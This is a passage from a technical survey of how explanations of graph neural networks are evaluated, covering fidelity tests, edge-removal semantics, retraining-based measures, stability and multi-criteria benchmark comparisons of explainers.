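5. Average each drop over the molecules, and repeat for other shares.

Published tests depart from this in several ways. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* measures the drop after removal only for compounds labelled mutagenic. It matches explanation sizes only roughly, because SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer don't rank all the edges. Feng and colleagues match the sizes but convert edge explanations to sets of nodes, using the endpoints of the top edges, so the test can remove edges that the explainer didn't highlight. If two neighbouring atoms have three bonds each and the explainer highlights only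 the bond between them, removing both atoms takes away five bonds.

*The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) calls an explanation necessary if its Fid+ is close to 1 and sufficient if its Fid− is close to 0. The first threshold is hard to apply when Fid+ measures the drop in probability. Deleting the red edges of Toy A reverses the decision but lowers the probability by only 0.61. If Fid+ counts changes of class instead, the same explanation scores 1.

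Papers also use the names in opposite senses. Fid+ usually refers to the deletion test and Fid− to the keep-only test. *QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025), which computes Shapley values with a simulated quantum computer, reverses them. Its Fid+ is the probability on the highlighted nodes alone minus the probability on the full graph, and its Fid− is the drop in probability after removing those nodes. The paper says a good explanation has a low Fid−, although by its formula, removing nodes with a large effect gives a high one. The reported Fid+ of 1.00 on one dataset doesn't fit the formula either. A two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of at least 0.5, so the probability can rise by at most 0.5.

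*BAGEL* avoids the signs by calling its two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Readers of other papers should check the formula before comparing any values.

### GraphFramEx and the combined score

*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) proposed a common protocol for testing explainers on node classification. The paper's first version lists three choices that depend on the user's needs: whether to explain the model or the data (the focus), whether to use fractional weights (the nature of the mask), and how to cut the ranking down to a subgraph (the mask transformation).

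The protocol's characterisation score, introduced earlier with equal weights, also lets users weight necessity and sufficiency differently:

$$C=\frac{w_++w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+}+\dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^-}}.$$

Suppose one explanation has a Fid+ of 0.9 and a Fid− of 0.5, and another has 0.5 and 0.1. With equal weights, both score 0.64. With weights of 0.7 for necessity and 0.3 for sufficiency, they score 0.73 and 0.58. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, so anyone who publishes a score needs to report them.

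Reversing the names can also invalidate the combined score. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) defines Fid+ in an appendix by keeping the important part and Fid− by removing it, then uses the formula above unchanged. As printed, the combined score would be 0 for an explanation that preserves every prediction when kept and changes every prediction when removed.

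In the GraphFramEx experiments, PageRank did well on the synthetic datasets but not on more complex graphs, where gradient-based methods did best. No method led on every criterion. Amara, Ying and colleagues also applied the protocol to fraud explanations on eBay's transaction graphs. These results gave users a reason to try plain gradients first on real data, but the tests run the model on altered graphs without checking whether it can handle them.

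### When the model has never seen such a graph

The out-of-distribution problem described for learned masks also affects these tests. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the NO₂ group of a mutagenic molecule. The group has only two bonds, so the keep-only test runs the model on a tiny fragment and may give the right bonds a poor score.

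*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) found evidence of this in the hidden states of a GIN trained on Mutag. In a two-dimensional plot of these states, the explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying also ranked three artificial explainers by a keep-only measure. "Truth" gave full weight to the known correct edges, "Inverse" gave full weight to all the others, and "Random" gave every edge a random weight. Inverse came first on a dataset of graphs made from images of digits, and Random came first on BA-2Motifs. The researchers attribute these results to out-of-distribution graphs, but explanation size may also have contributed. Larger explanations tend to score better, and the researchers used the artificial explainers' full masks. In the digit graphs, about 24% of the edges are correct, so Inverse kept about three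 times as many edges as Truth.

### Retraining on the reduced graphs

GInX-Eval tries to make the altered graphs familiar by training the model on them. For each explainer, it works as follows:

1. Remove the top-scoring 10% of edges from every training and test graph.
2. Fine-tune the trained model on the reduced training graphs, continuing from its existing weights.
3. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
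4. Repeat with larger shares of edges removed, up to 90%.

The GInX score at share $t$ is the error rate, $1-\mathrm{accuracy}(t)$. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to increases in error that come early:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\ldots,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big].$$

A 0.3 fall in accuracy adds 0.3 to the score if it happens when the first tenth of the edges is removed, but only 0.06 at the last step.

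The artificial explainers provide a check on the procedure. On a dataset where graphs contain either houses or grids, removing the edges chosen by Inverse lowered accuracy without fine-tuning, even though those edges were irrelevant to the label. After fine-tuning, removing them no longer lowered accuracy, but removing the correct edges still caused a sharp drop. In this case, at least, fine-tuning separated the loss of useful edges from the effect of unfamiliar graphs.

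Amara, El-Assady and Ying then tested popular explainers on two synthetic and four real-world datasets. They concluded that Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, single removal, PGExplainer and RCExplainer (an earlier counterfactual method, not the reinforcement-learning one) did no better than random scores, but that GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did. This contradicts GraphFramEx, which found that gradient-based methods had an advantage.

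The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Random did about as well as Truth on every dataset with known answers except one of benzene rings. A test that barely separates the correct answer from a random one is of little use for comparing the methods in between. Random removal also often breaks the motif. Removing 30% of edges at random takes at least one edge from a six-edge house in about 88% of graphs. Removing 10% does so in about 47%, so comparisons are more informative when a smaller share of edges is removed.

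Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. In the earlier example, a model recognises mutagenic compounds by a harmless fragment. A faithful explainer highlights the fragment, and the test removes it. During fine-tuning, the model can learn to use the harmful group instead, so accuracy stays high and the explainer gets a poor score. GInX-Eval measures how much information about the label the edges carry that the rest of the graph can't replace. This is useful for checking an answer key, but it doesn't measure what the original model used.

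The procedure also requires a lot of computation. Testing twelve explainers at nine levels takes 108 fine-tuning runs for each dataset and architecture. Amara, El-Assady and Ying recommend the procedure for validating other measures rather than for routine use.

### Removing edges in small random samples

Zheng and colleagues leave the model unchanged and alter the graph less. They start from a definition in information theory: a good explanation is small, and once it is known, the rest of the graph says almost nothing more about the model's prediction. Estimating that quantity directly is impractical, so they use random partial removal. In simplified notation, the two tests become

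$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)-f(G\setminus S_{\alpha_1})\big],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)-f(S\cup R_{\alpha_2})\big].$$

Here $S_{\alpha_1}$ contains each highlighted edge with probability $\alpha_1$, and $R_{\alpha_2}$ contains each of the other edges with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives the ordinary tests. With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, most edges remain in both tests, and the altered graphs look more like the training data.

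On BA-2Motifs with a GCN, Zheng and colleagues found that the ordinary deletion score was highest for explanations that lacked half the correct edges. They report that the robust versions of the score agreed better with known answers on synthetic and real datasets.

Removing only a small sample of edges makes edges that are both necessary look much more important than edges that can replace each other. In Toy B, where the red edges are substitutes, deleting both lowers the output by 1. If the test removes each with probability 0.1, it removes both only 1% of the time, and the expected drop is 0.01. In Toy C, where both edges are necessary, the expected drop is 0.19. The ordinary deletion test gives both explanations a score of 1.

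The size of the explanation also affects the result. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, the test removes no bonds from a two-bond NO₂ group in 81% of samples, but it removes two bonds on average from a 20-bond explanation. A fair comparison still has to use explanations of similar size.

F-Fidelity, published by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues in 2025, first fine-tunes the model on inputs with small, randomly chosen parts masked, without using any explainer. It then masks random portions of each explanation, keeping the changes similar to those used in fine-tuning. F-Fidelity tests every explainer on the same fine-tuned model, whereas GInX-Eval trains a different one for each.

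This avoids a form of leakage. If an explainer highlights edges around busy nodes in one class and edges at the margins in the other, a model fine-tuned on graphs with those edges removed can learn to predict the class from the gaps. Its accuracy then stays high even if the removed edges were important. In experiments on images, time series and text, F-Fidelity came closer than earlier measures to ranking explainers and deliberately degraded copies of them in the expected order. Experiments on graphs would be needed to show that this advantage carries over. The fine-tuned model may also arrive at its predictions differently from the original.

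### Altering the rest of the graph

*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes another test, OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness (OAR), which holds the explanation subgraph fixed and alters the edges around it. If the explanation contains what the model relies on, these changes should have little effect on the model's prediction. OAR gives less weight to altered graphs that look unlike the original data. A simplified version, SimOAR, runs faster but performs slightly worse.

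In Toy B, keeping either red edge preserves the output whatever happens to the other, so a single edge passes. In Toy A, a single red edge preserves the class when it is the only edge kept, but not under every alteration of the other edges. If the test deletes the other two red edges and leaves the blue one, the logit falls to 0, which favours neither class. This test is stricter than keeping one edge alone because it also includes evidence left out of the explanation.

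*BAGEL* uses a related idea for feature explanations, replacing the rest of the input with random noise and measuring how well the prediction is preserved. In both methods, almost any explanation passes if the alterations are too mild, and alterations that are too strong again produce graphs unfamiliar to the model. OAR's weighting also depends on judging which graphs are realistic, and a general graph model may not distinguish, for example, chemically stable molecules from unstable ones.

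MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer, described earlier, use realistic surroundings to train explainers rather than to judge them.

### Generalisation as a measure of explanation quality

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps a new model generalise. They assume that the true causes of a label remain predictive when other properties of the graphs change. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) works as follows:

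1. Divide the graphs into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, and train a GNN on one group.
2. Run an explainer and find the connected pattern that it highlights most often.
3. Mark every occurrence of this pattern in the positive training graphs as important.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty on its gradients at the unmarked nodes, so that it relies less on them.
5. Compare the two GNNs on the other groups.

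The score is the percentage change in performance:

$$\mathrm{EGS}=100\times\frac{P_{\text{guided}}-P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

For example, if balanced accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the score is 5. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models across two synthetic datasets, two molecular datasets, four architectures and eight explainers. With a GAT, guidance from the known correct nodes improved performance in every setting in their main table, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. With a GIN, it reduced performance in two settings on a molecular dataset.

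These gains may be overstated, because Zhang and colleagues report the best result among the remaining groups. If guidance had no effect, and performance in each of three independent groups were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the best result would still be positive seven times out of eight.

On the dataset with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most frequent pattern was a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important and had nothing left to penalise, which made the second GNN the same as an ordinary one. These zeros result from how the procedure extracts patterns and don't show that the explainers' original scores were useless.

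EGS also measures something different from the deletion test. If the original model relies on a harmless fragment, a new model guided by a faithful explanation should generalise worse. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation is faithful but the original model is bad. The measure is useful to a chemist looking for the real cause of a property, but not to a bank that needs to know why its existing model flagged an account.

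### Two meanings of removal

All these tests need a rule for removing an edge. Amara, El-Assady and Ying compared deleting edges from the graph with setting their weights to zero. The top three methods differed between the two rules on every dataset except the one with benzene rings. After fine-tuning, deleting edges lowered accuracy by roughly ten times as much as setting their weights to zero. Amara and colleagues suggest that the model can still use some of the structure when edges have zero weight.

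*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) examines two ways to remove an edge. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes degrees, normalisation and attention. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero but keeps the weights computed from the original graph.

A node that averages three messages with values 6, 3 and 9 receives 6. If we remove the first two messages by structural deletion, the remaining message has weight 1 and the node receives 9, a rise of 3. If we use message suppression instead, the remaining message keeps its original weight of 1/3 and the node receives 3, a fall of 3. The model and the highlighted edges are the same in both tests.

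For a layer that adds up weighted messages, the difference in what node $v$ receives in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,m_{uv},$$

where $U$ contains the removed arcs, $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}$ is its weight. In the example, this is $(1-\tfrac13)\times 9=6$, the difference between 9 and 3. The removed messages don't appear in the sum at all. The whole gap comes from the messages that survive.

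A GCN shows the same effect on the six coloured neighbours from the first section. Suppressing the two grey messages changes nothing, because they are already zero. Deleting the two grey edges lowers the centre's degree and raises the weight of every other message from 0.27 to 0.32, so the sum rises from 0.53 to 0.63. Whether the grey edges influenced the model therefore depends on whether "removing" them means suppressing their messages or deleting them from the graph.

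### When the two kinds of removal agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give identical outputs if the final readout uses only the node states and every layer meets two conditions. First, adding messages of zero must leave the aggregate unchanged. A sum meets this condition, but a mean doesn't, because zeros still count towards the number of messages. Second, the weight of each surviving message must not depend on which other edges are present.

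The proof goes layer by layer. Both versions start with the same node features, so they produce the same messages in the first layer. The surviving messages have the same weights, and the suppressed ones add nothing, so both versions give each node the same new state. The same argument applies to each later layer.

To illustrate the conditions, Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible removal on a small graph with untrained models. The table gives the largest difference they found between the two logits.

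| Layer | Zero messages have no effect | Weights independent of other edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A layer could multiply each message by the number of neighbours and then take the mean, and the two violations would cancel out. For the common architectures, though, the table shows that the choice doesn't matter for a standard GIN but can matter for a GCN or an attention model.

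### Crossing the explainer with the test

Explainers also alter edges while computing their scores, so the same choice applies to them as to the test. Integrated gradients can scale an edge before the model computes degrees and attention, or scale its message afterwards. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges both ways and evaluated each ranking with both kinds of removal.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of arcs, and plotted the drop in the output. The deletion area is the area under this curve. Let $F_{SM}$ be the area for the ranking built with structural deletion and tested with message suppression, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Two differences then compare the rankings under each test:

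$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM}.$$

If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking beats the other under the kind of removal used to build it. Their sum, $D=C_S+C_M$, measures how much the comparison between the rankings depends on the test. $D$ can be positive even when the same ranking wins both tests, as the structural ranking does when $C_S=2$ and $C_M=-1$, which gives $D=1$.

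The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets. For each combination of dataset and architecture, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. The nine GIN combinations served as controls, where the two kinds of removal agreed to within 0.00001 on the logit. They excluded the Tox21 models, which predicted the same class for almost every molecule, leaving eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations.

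| Dataset and model | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ | Each ranking better under its own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 | No |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 | Yes |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 | Yes |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 | No |
| Mutag, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 | Yes |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 | Yes |
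| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 | Yes |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 | Yes |
| Mutag, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 | Yes |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 | Yes |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 | Yes |

Which ranking did better depended on the test in ten of the eleven cases, and in nine of them each ranking did better under its own kind of removal. The differences are large enough to matter. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, $C_S$ was 0.892 over half the removal range, so under structural deletion the structural ranking lowered the logit by about 1.8 more, on average, than the other ranking did.

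For the exception, BA-2Motifs, the confidence interval for the average $D$ included zero. This average can mislead because $D$ was +0.43 for two-layer models and −0.92 for four-layer models.

The results also depended on the choice of output and on whether one or both arcs of an undirected edge were removed. SPMotif had a clear positive $D$ only on the logit of the predicted class, and BA-2Motifs only on its probability. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both arcs together, each ranking did better under its own test in all eleven cases. Removing only one arc leaves the message in the other direction intact, which makes little sense for a chemical bond.

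These results don't show that either kind of removal is better. If a bank customer asks whether their account would still have been flagged without a certain transfer, structural deletion fits, because the account would then have had one fewer transfer. If an engineer asks whether the model used the information sent along an edge, message suppression fits better. Both can create conditions unlike those in training, since deletion can leave an impossible molecule and suppression can produce internal states that never occurred in training.

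### GNNExplainer and SubgraphX under the same scrutiny

PyG's GNNExplainer scales messages after normalisation, so its mask corresponds to message suppression. Someone who tests the mask by deleting edges from the graph unintentionally mixes the two kinds of removal.

Di Mauro and colleagues tested each of PyG's rankings both ways. On the logit, the deletion areas differed clearly in seven of the eleven cases, five favouring suppression and two favouring deletion. They also built a structural version of GNNExplainer and repeated the crossed experiment. Each version did better under its own test in only four cases, compared with nine for integrated gradients. This evidence is weaker because repeated runs of GNNExplainer often disagreed about the ranking, and Di Mauro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

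The comparison of GNNExplainer with SubgraphX used only structural deletion and removed the same number of arcs for both methods. Removing GNNExplainer's arcs changed the predicted class more often than removing SubgraphX's in seven of the nine completed cases. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, the gap was 7.2 percentage points, but the difference in the logit was too uncertain to favour either method, as were all the keep-only comparisons. SubgraphX looks for connected sets of nodes, so this test doesn't show which method explains the model better.

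### Good scores without an explanation

Even with a clear definition of removal, an explanation can pass a test without describing how the model works. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, ICLR 2025) shows that an explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. The single red edge of Toy A is an example, since it preserves the class on its own but not under every change to the other edges.

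They also prove a limit that applies to ordinary GNNs, and therefore to post-hoc explainers. If a GNN is injective, meaning it always gives different outputs for different inputs, a perfectly faithful explanation is uninformative. Changing any edge within the model's reach changes the output at least slightly, so an explanation can guarantee an unchanged output only if it contains all those edges. GIN's sum was designed to make it possible to tell different inputs apart.

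In practice, evaluators accept small changes, which avoids this result but makes the explanation depend on the tolerance. For example, suppose each red neighbour adds 1 to the logit and each of 50 grey neighbours adds 0.001. With no tolerance, the explanation must include every grey edge, but with a tolerance of 0.1 it can omit them all.

The limit doesn't apply in the same way to self-explaining GNNs, in which one module selects a subgraph and another predicts from it alone. Edges outside the subgraph can't affect the second module directly, but they can influence which subgraph the first module selects. A later paper shows how serious this can be.

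*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that a self-explaining GNN can predict accurately while presenting a subgraph unrelated to what determined the prediction. For example, the first module of a bank's model might classify a customer by nationality, then select a rent payment if the account is to be flagged and a grocery payment if it isn't. The second module, which predicts from the selected subgraph, only has to learn this code. Keeping the rent payment alone preserves the flag, so the explanation looks sufficient even though the rent had nothing to do with the decision. Azzolin and colleagues found that most faithfulness measures can miss such cases, and they proposed one that detects them. They planted some misleading explanations deliberately, but found that others arose in ordinary training.

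A code of this kind can't develop between a post-hoc explainer and the model, because the model is already fixed. But a subgraph can still preserve a prediction for reasons that have nothing to do with the original graph. The BA-2Motifs model from the previous section, for example, predicts "cycle" whenever it detects no house. For a graph with a cycle, any single edge from the base gives exactly the same logit as the full graph. That edge has a perfect keep-only score and very high sparsity, but it doesn't explain the prediction. The deletion test doesn't help, because removing any edge leaves the output unchanged.

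Optimising for the test makes such accidents more likely. An explainer that searches thousands of subgraphs for the one with the best keep-only score may find one on which the model gives the right class by accident. A different test, such as making small changes to the surrounding edges, is therefore more informative than repeating the score the explainer optimised.

### What to report

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend stating the kind of removal, the output, the target class and the unit of removal. The problems above suggest a somewhat longer list:

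1. Whether the test recomputes degrees and attention after removing an edge, silences its message, or replaces the message with something else. If the question doesn't settle the choice, the test should use both deletion and suppression.
2. The full formula, including whether the output is a logit, a probability or a change of class, and whether high or low values are good.
3. Whether the target is the model's original prediction or the correct label.
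4. Whether the test removes arcs, undirected edges or nodes, and how it converted scores from one to another.
5. How many edges each explanation contains, and the result for the same number of random edges.
6. Which graphs the average includes, and whether the test uses the original model or a fine-tuned copy.

A complete result might read: "For 500 correctly classified molecules, we deleted the top 10% of bonds in both directions and recomputed all degrees. This lowered the logit of the predicted class by 1.2 on average, compared with 0.5 when we deleted the same number of random bonds." A reader could repeat that test and see that it did not measure the effect of silencing messages while keeping the bonds, or which bonds would be enough on their own to preserve the prediction.

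## Repeatability, running time and comparisons on several criteria

The deletion and keep-only tests evaluate one list of edge scores at a time. If the explainer returns a different list on its next run, a good result applies only to the first run. Scores can change when someone reruns the same explainer on the same prediction, when the graph changes slightly by accident, or when someone changes the graph on purpose.

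### Running the same explainer again

Edge gradients, single removal and GATT give the same scores on every run because they involve no randomness. EdgeSHAPer samples random graphs and GNNExplainer starts from random weights, so their scores can vary between runs. More samples bring EdgeSHAPer's averages closer to fixed values, but more optimisation steps don't necessarily bring two GNNExplainer runs closer together, because a model like Toy B has several equally good masks.

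In a pilot for *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer for up to 1,600 passes, 16 times PyG's default, and could not confirm that the ranking had converged at any run length. Different restarts gave substantially different top edges. In the exploratory GNNExplainer comparison from the previous section, restarts of 100 passes on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. The trained model was the same each time, so the variation came from the explainer.

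Averaging edge scores over several restarts makes them steadier but can hide differences between runs. If half the runs on Toy B keep one edge and half keep the other, each edge averages 0.5, a mask that no run produced. Counting how often each edge appears, and which edges appear together, would show that the two edges substitute for each other.

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) used GCN, GAT and GIN models to distinguish graphs with randomly placed edges from Barabási-Albert graphs. Each node had four features: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are joined to each other) and its core number (the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ edges). Every model was 100% accurate, but the importance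 that GNNExplainer gave these features varied widely with the number of layers, the size of the hidden states and the random seed.

The study measured the importance of node features, not edges. It also retrained the model for each new seed, so Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either the model or the explainer could have caused the change. They expected degree to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. But if each new node in a Barabási-Albert graph arrives with three edges, almost every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers vary in a random graph. A model could therefore separate the classes by core number, so a high score for that feature isn't necessarily a mistake.

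Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, kept these causes apart by varying the graph, the explainer's seed and the GNN's architecture separately. They compared the edge sets $S$ and $S'$ from two explanations by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(S,S')=\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}.$$

Two ten-edge explanations that share five edges have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. Kosan and colleagues point out that running an explainer with different seeds can give dissimilar explanations of the same model, because the loss it minimises has many local minima.

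### Small changes to the graph

Real graphs contain errors, such as a missing citation or a transfer that a bank recorded twice. When Kosan and colleagues added and deleted a few edges, they found that all the methods they tested had stability problems.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, asked how large such changes can be. They altered a node's features slightly or rewired a few of its edges, and defined instability as the distance between the explanations before and after. For gradients with respect to node features, they give the bound

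$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}}f-\nabla_{x_u}f\|\le\gamma\,\|x_{u'}-x_u\|,$$

where $x_u$ and $x_{u'}$ are the original and altered features of node $u$, and $\gamma$ depends on the model's weights and on how much its prediction changed. For GraphMask, the bound is

$$\|z^{(\ell)}_{u'v}-z^{(\ell)}_{uv}\|\le\gamma^{(\ell)}\,\|q^{(\ell)}_{u'v}-q^{(\ell)}_{uv}\|,$$

where $z$ is the gate on a message in layer $\ell$ and $q$ joins the states of its two end nodes. They also derive a bound for GraphLIME, which fits a simple model to the GNN's behaviour around a node and scores features.

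These bounds guarantee less about edge scores than they seem to. The gradient bound concerns features, so it doesn't cover an added or deleted edge. It also assumes only that the activation function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. ReLU meets that condition, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Any move across zero, however small, therefore changes the gradient by 1, so the bound can't hold for any fixed $\gamma$. The GraphMask bound does apply to edges, but one new edge may change the node states greatly, and the gates may then change greatly too.

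The measured values are more informative. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of edges in each explanation.

| Method | Instability, credit defaults | Instability, Arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.381 |
| GraphMask | 0.036 | 0.125 |

Two independent random selections of a quarter of the edges differ, on average, on a fraction $2\times0.25\times0.75=0.375$ of all edges. GNNExplainer's explanations before and after a small change to the graph therefore had no more in common than two random selections. Some of the difference must come from its random starting weights, and a rerun on the unchanged graph would have shown how much.

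GraphMask's low instability doesn't make it the best method, because an explainer that always returned the same edges would have an instability of 0. On Arxiv, GraphMask was the least faithful of the nine methods by the paper's measure, with an error of 0.586 against 0.431 for random edges. On the credit data, it was the most faithful.

A faithful score sometimes has to change even when the prediction doesn't. In Toy B, removing either red edge alone has no effect. If one is missing from the data, the output is still 1, but removing the other now lowers it to 0. The remaining edge's single-removal score rises from 0 to 1, and both scores are correct.

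### Changes that someone makes on purpose

Accidental errors are rarely the worst possible ones. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for small changes to the graph that preserve the model's correct prediction but alter the explanation as much as possible. The changes had to keep the original explanatory edges and leave the graph's overall structure similar. Changing only two edges could make up to 70% of the explanatory edges differ. The same changes affected other kinds of explainer, and for one of these, half of the explanatory edges changed.

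*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) similarly reports that changes designed against PGExplainer also disrupted Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. Switching to another explainer is therefore not a reliable defence.

Li and colleagues give the example of a malicious user on a social network who connects to ordinary users. The model still flags the malicious user, but the explanation may now highlight the ordinary ones. A bank's investigators could be misled in the same way if they treated highlighted transfers as evidence against the accounts at the other end. They could not detect the problem from the prediction, which would stay the same.

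The 70% figure comes from a deliberate search for damaging changes, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary errors have such effects. Part of the difference may also be legitimate, as in Toy B, if the new edges change what the model depends on. Testing the old and new explanations on the altered graph would help to distinguish an error in the explainer from a real change in the model's behaviour.

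### Comparing methods on several criteria

A repeatable method can still be wrong, and an accurate one can be too slow to use. Kosan and colleagues compared seven methods that look for edges sufficient for a prediction and four counterfactual methods, which look for changes that reverse it. None was best on every dataset. RCExplainer, a counterfactual method, preserved predictions very well on Mutag but poorly on a set of film-industry networks and on Graph-SST2. The counterfactual methods often proposed changes that broke the rules of the domain, for example by turning a molecule into one that can't exist.

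*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million generated explanations. Each of five datasets (Cora, a network of GitHub developers, BA-Shapes, a network of films and a synthetic graph) has one task about nodes and one about edges, such as predicting whether a citation exists. With 100 targets per task and two models, a GCN and a GAT, there were 16,000 combinations of target, model and explainer. Most of the two million explanations were therefore repeats, which are needed to measure stability.

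Nerini and colleagues measured four things:

- **Stability** compares two runs on the same input. After scaling each list of scores to length 1, it is 1 minus half the distance between them.
- **Effective compactness** is the number of edges one must remove, from the top of the ranking, before the class changes or a numerical prediction moves past a threshold. It stops at 100, and lower is better.
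- **Pertinence** is how often removal in ranked order lowers the output more than removal in random order.
- **Time** is the number of seconds per explanation.

They also scored node features, but the results below are for edges. Each task column averages over datasets and both models.

| Explainer | Pertinence, node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression | Stability |
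|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96–0.99 |
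| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.80–0.89 |

Deconvolution, another gradient method, discards negative signals during backpropagation. The compactness results follow a similar order but vary widely between datasets and models.

| Explainer | Edges removed, node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 38.4 | 24.5 | 50.9 | 49.0 |
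| Integrated gradients | 37.0 | 24.9 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 39.6 | 24.5 | 51.3 | 49.0 |
| Deconvolution | 39.6 | 24.5 | 50.7 | 49.0 |
| LRP | 43.1 | 37.0 | 63.9 | 56.3 |
| Saliency | 42.1 | 32.6 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.3 | 74.6 |
| GraphMask | 61.4 | 56.3 | 82.9 | 78.1 |

A method is non-dominated on two criteria if no other method is at least as good on both and better on one. Nerini and colleagues find that Input×Gradient and integrated gradients are non-dominated on pertinence and compactness. On pertinence and running time, LRP and saliency are also non-dominated because they are fast, and guided backpropagation and deconvolution come close to Input×Gradient on edges. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default.

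In an unweighted graph, that recommendation amounts to using the plain edge gradient, because every edge has weight 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. Saliency usually takes the gradient's absolute value, which ranks edges that count against the prediction near the top. This probably explains its lower scores. The identical regression results for three of the methods are probably not independent support, because all three may have computed the same edge scores. The regression models used LeakyReLU, while guided backpropagation and deconvolution normally alter only the gradients of ReLU units.

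Nerini and colleagues attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the model's internals, but both methods train their masks with gradients through the model. GraphMask's times, 3 to 12 seconds per explanation, suggest that they used the version that optimises each target separately. That version did badly in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' own synthetic test, so the results may be weak evidence about the amortised version.

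### What the scores and thresholds mean

Pertinence uses the output $C(k)$ after $k$ removals. If $K$ is the effective compactness, then for one random order

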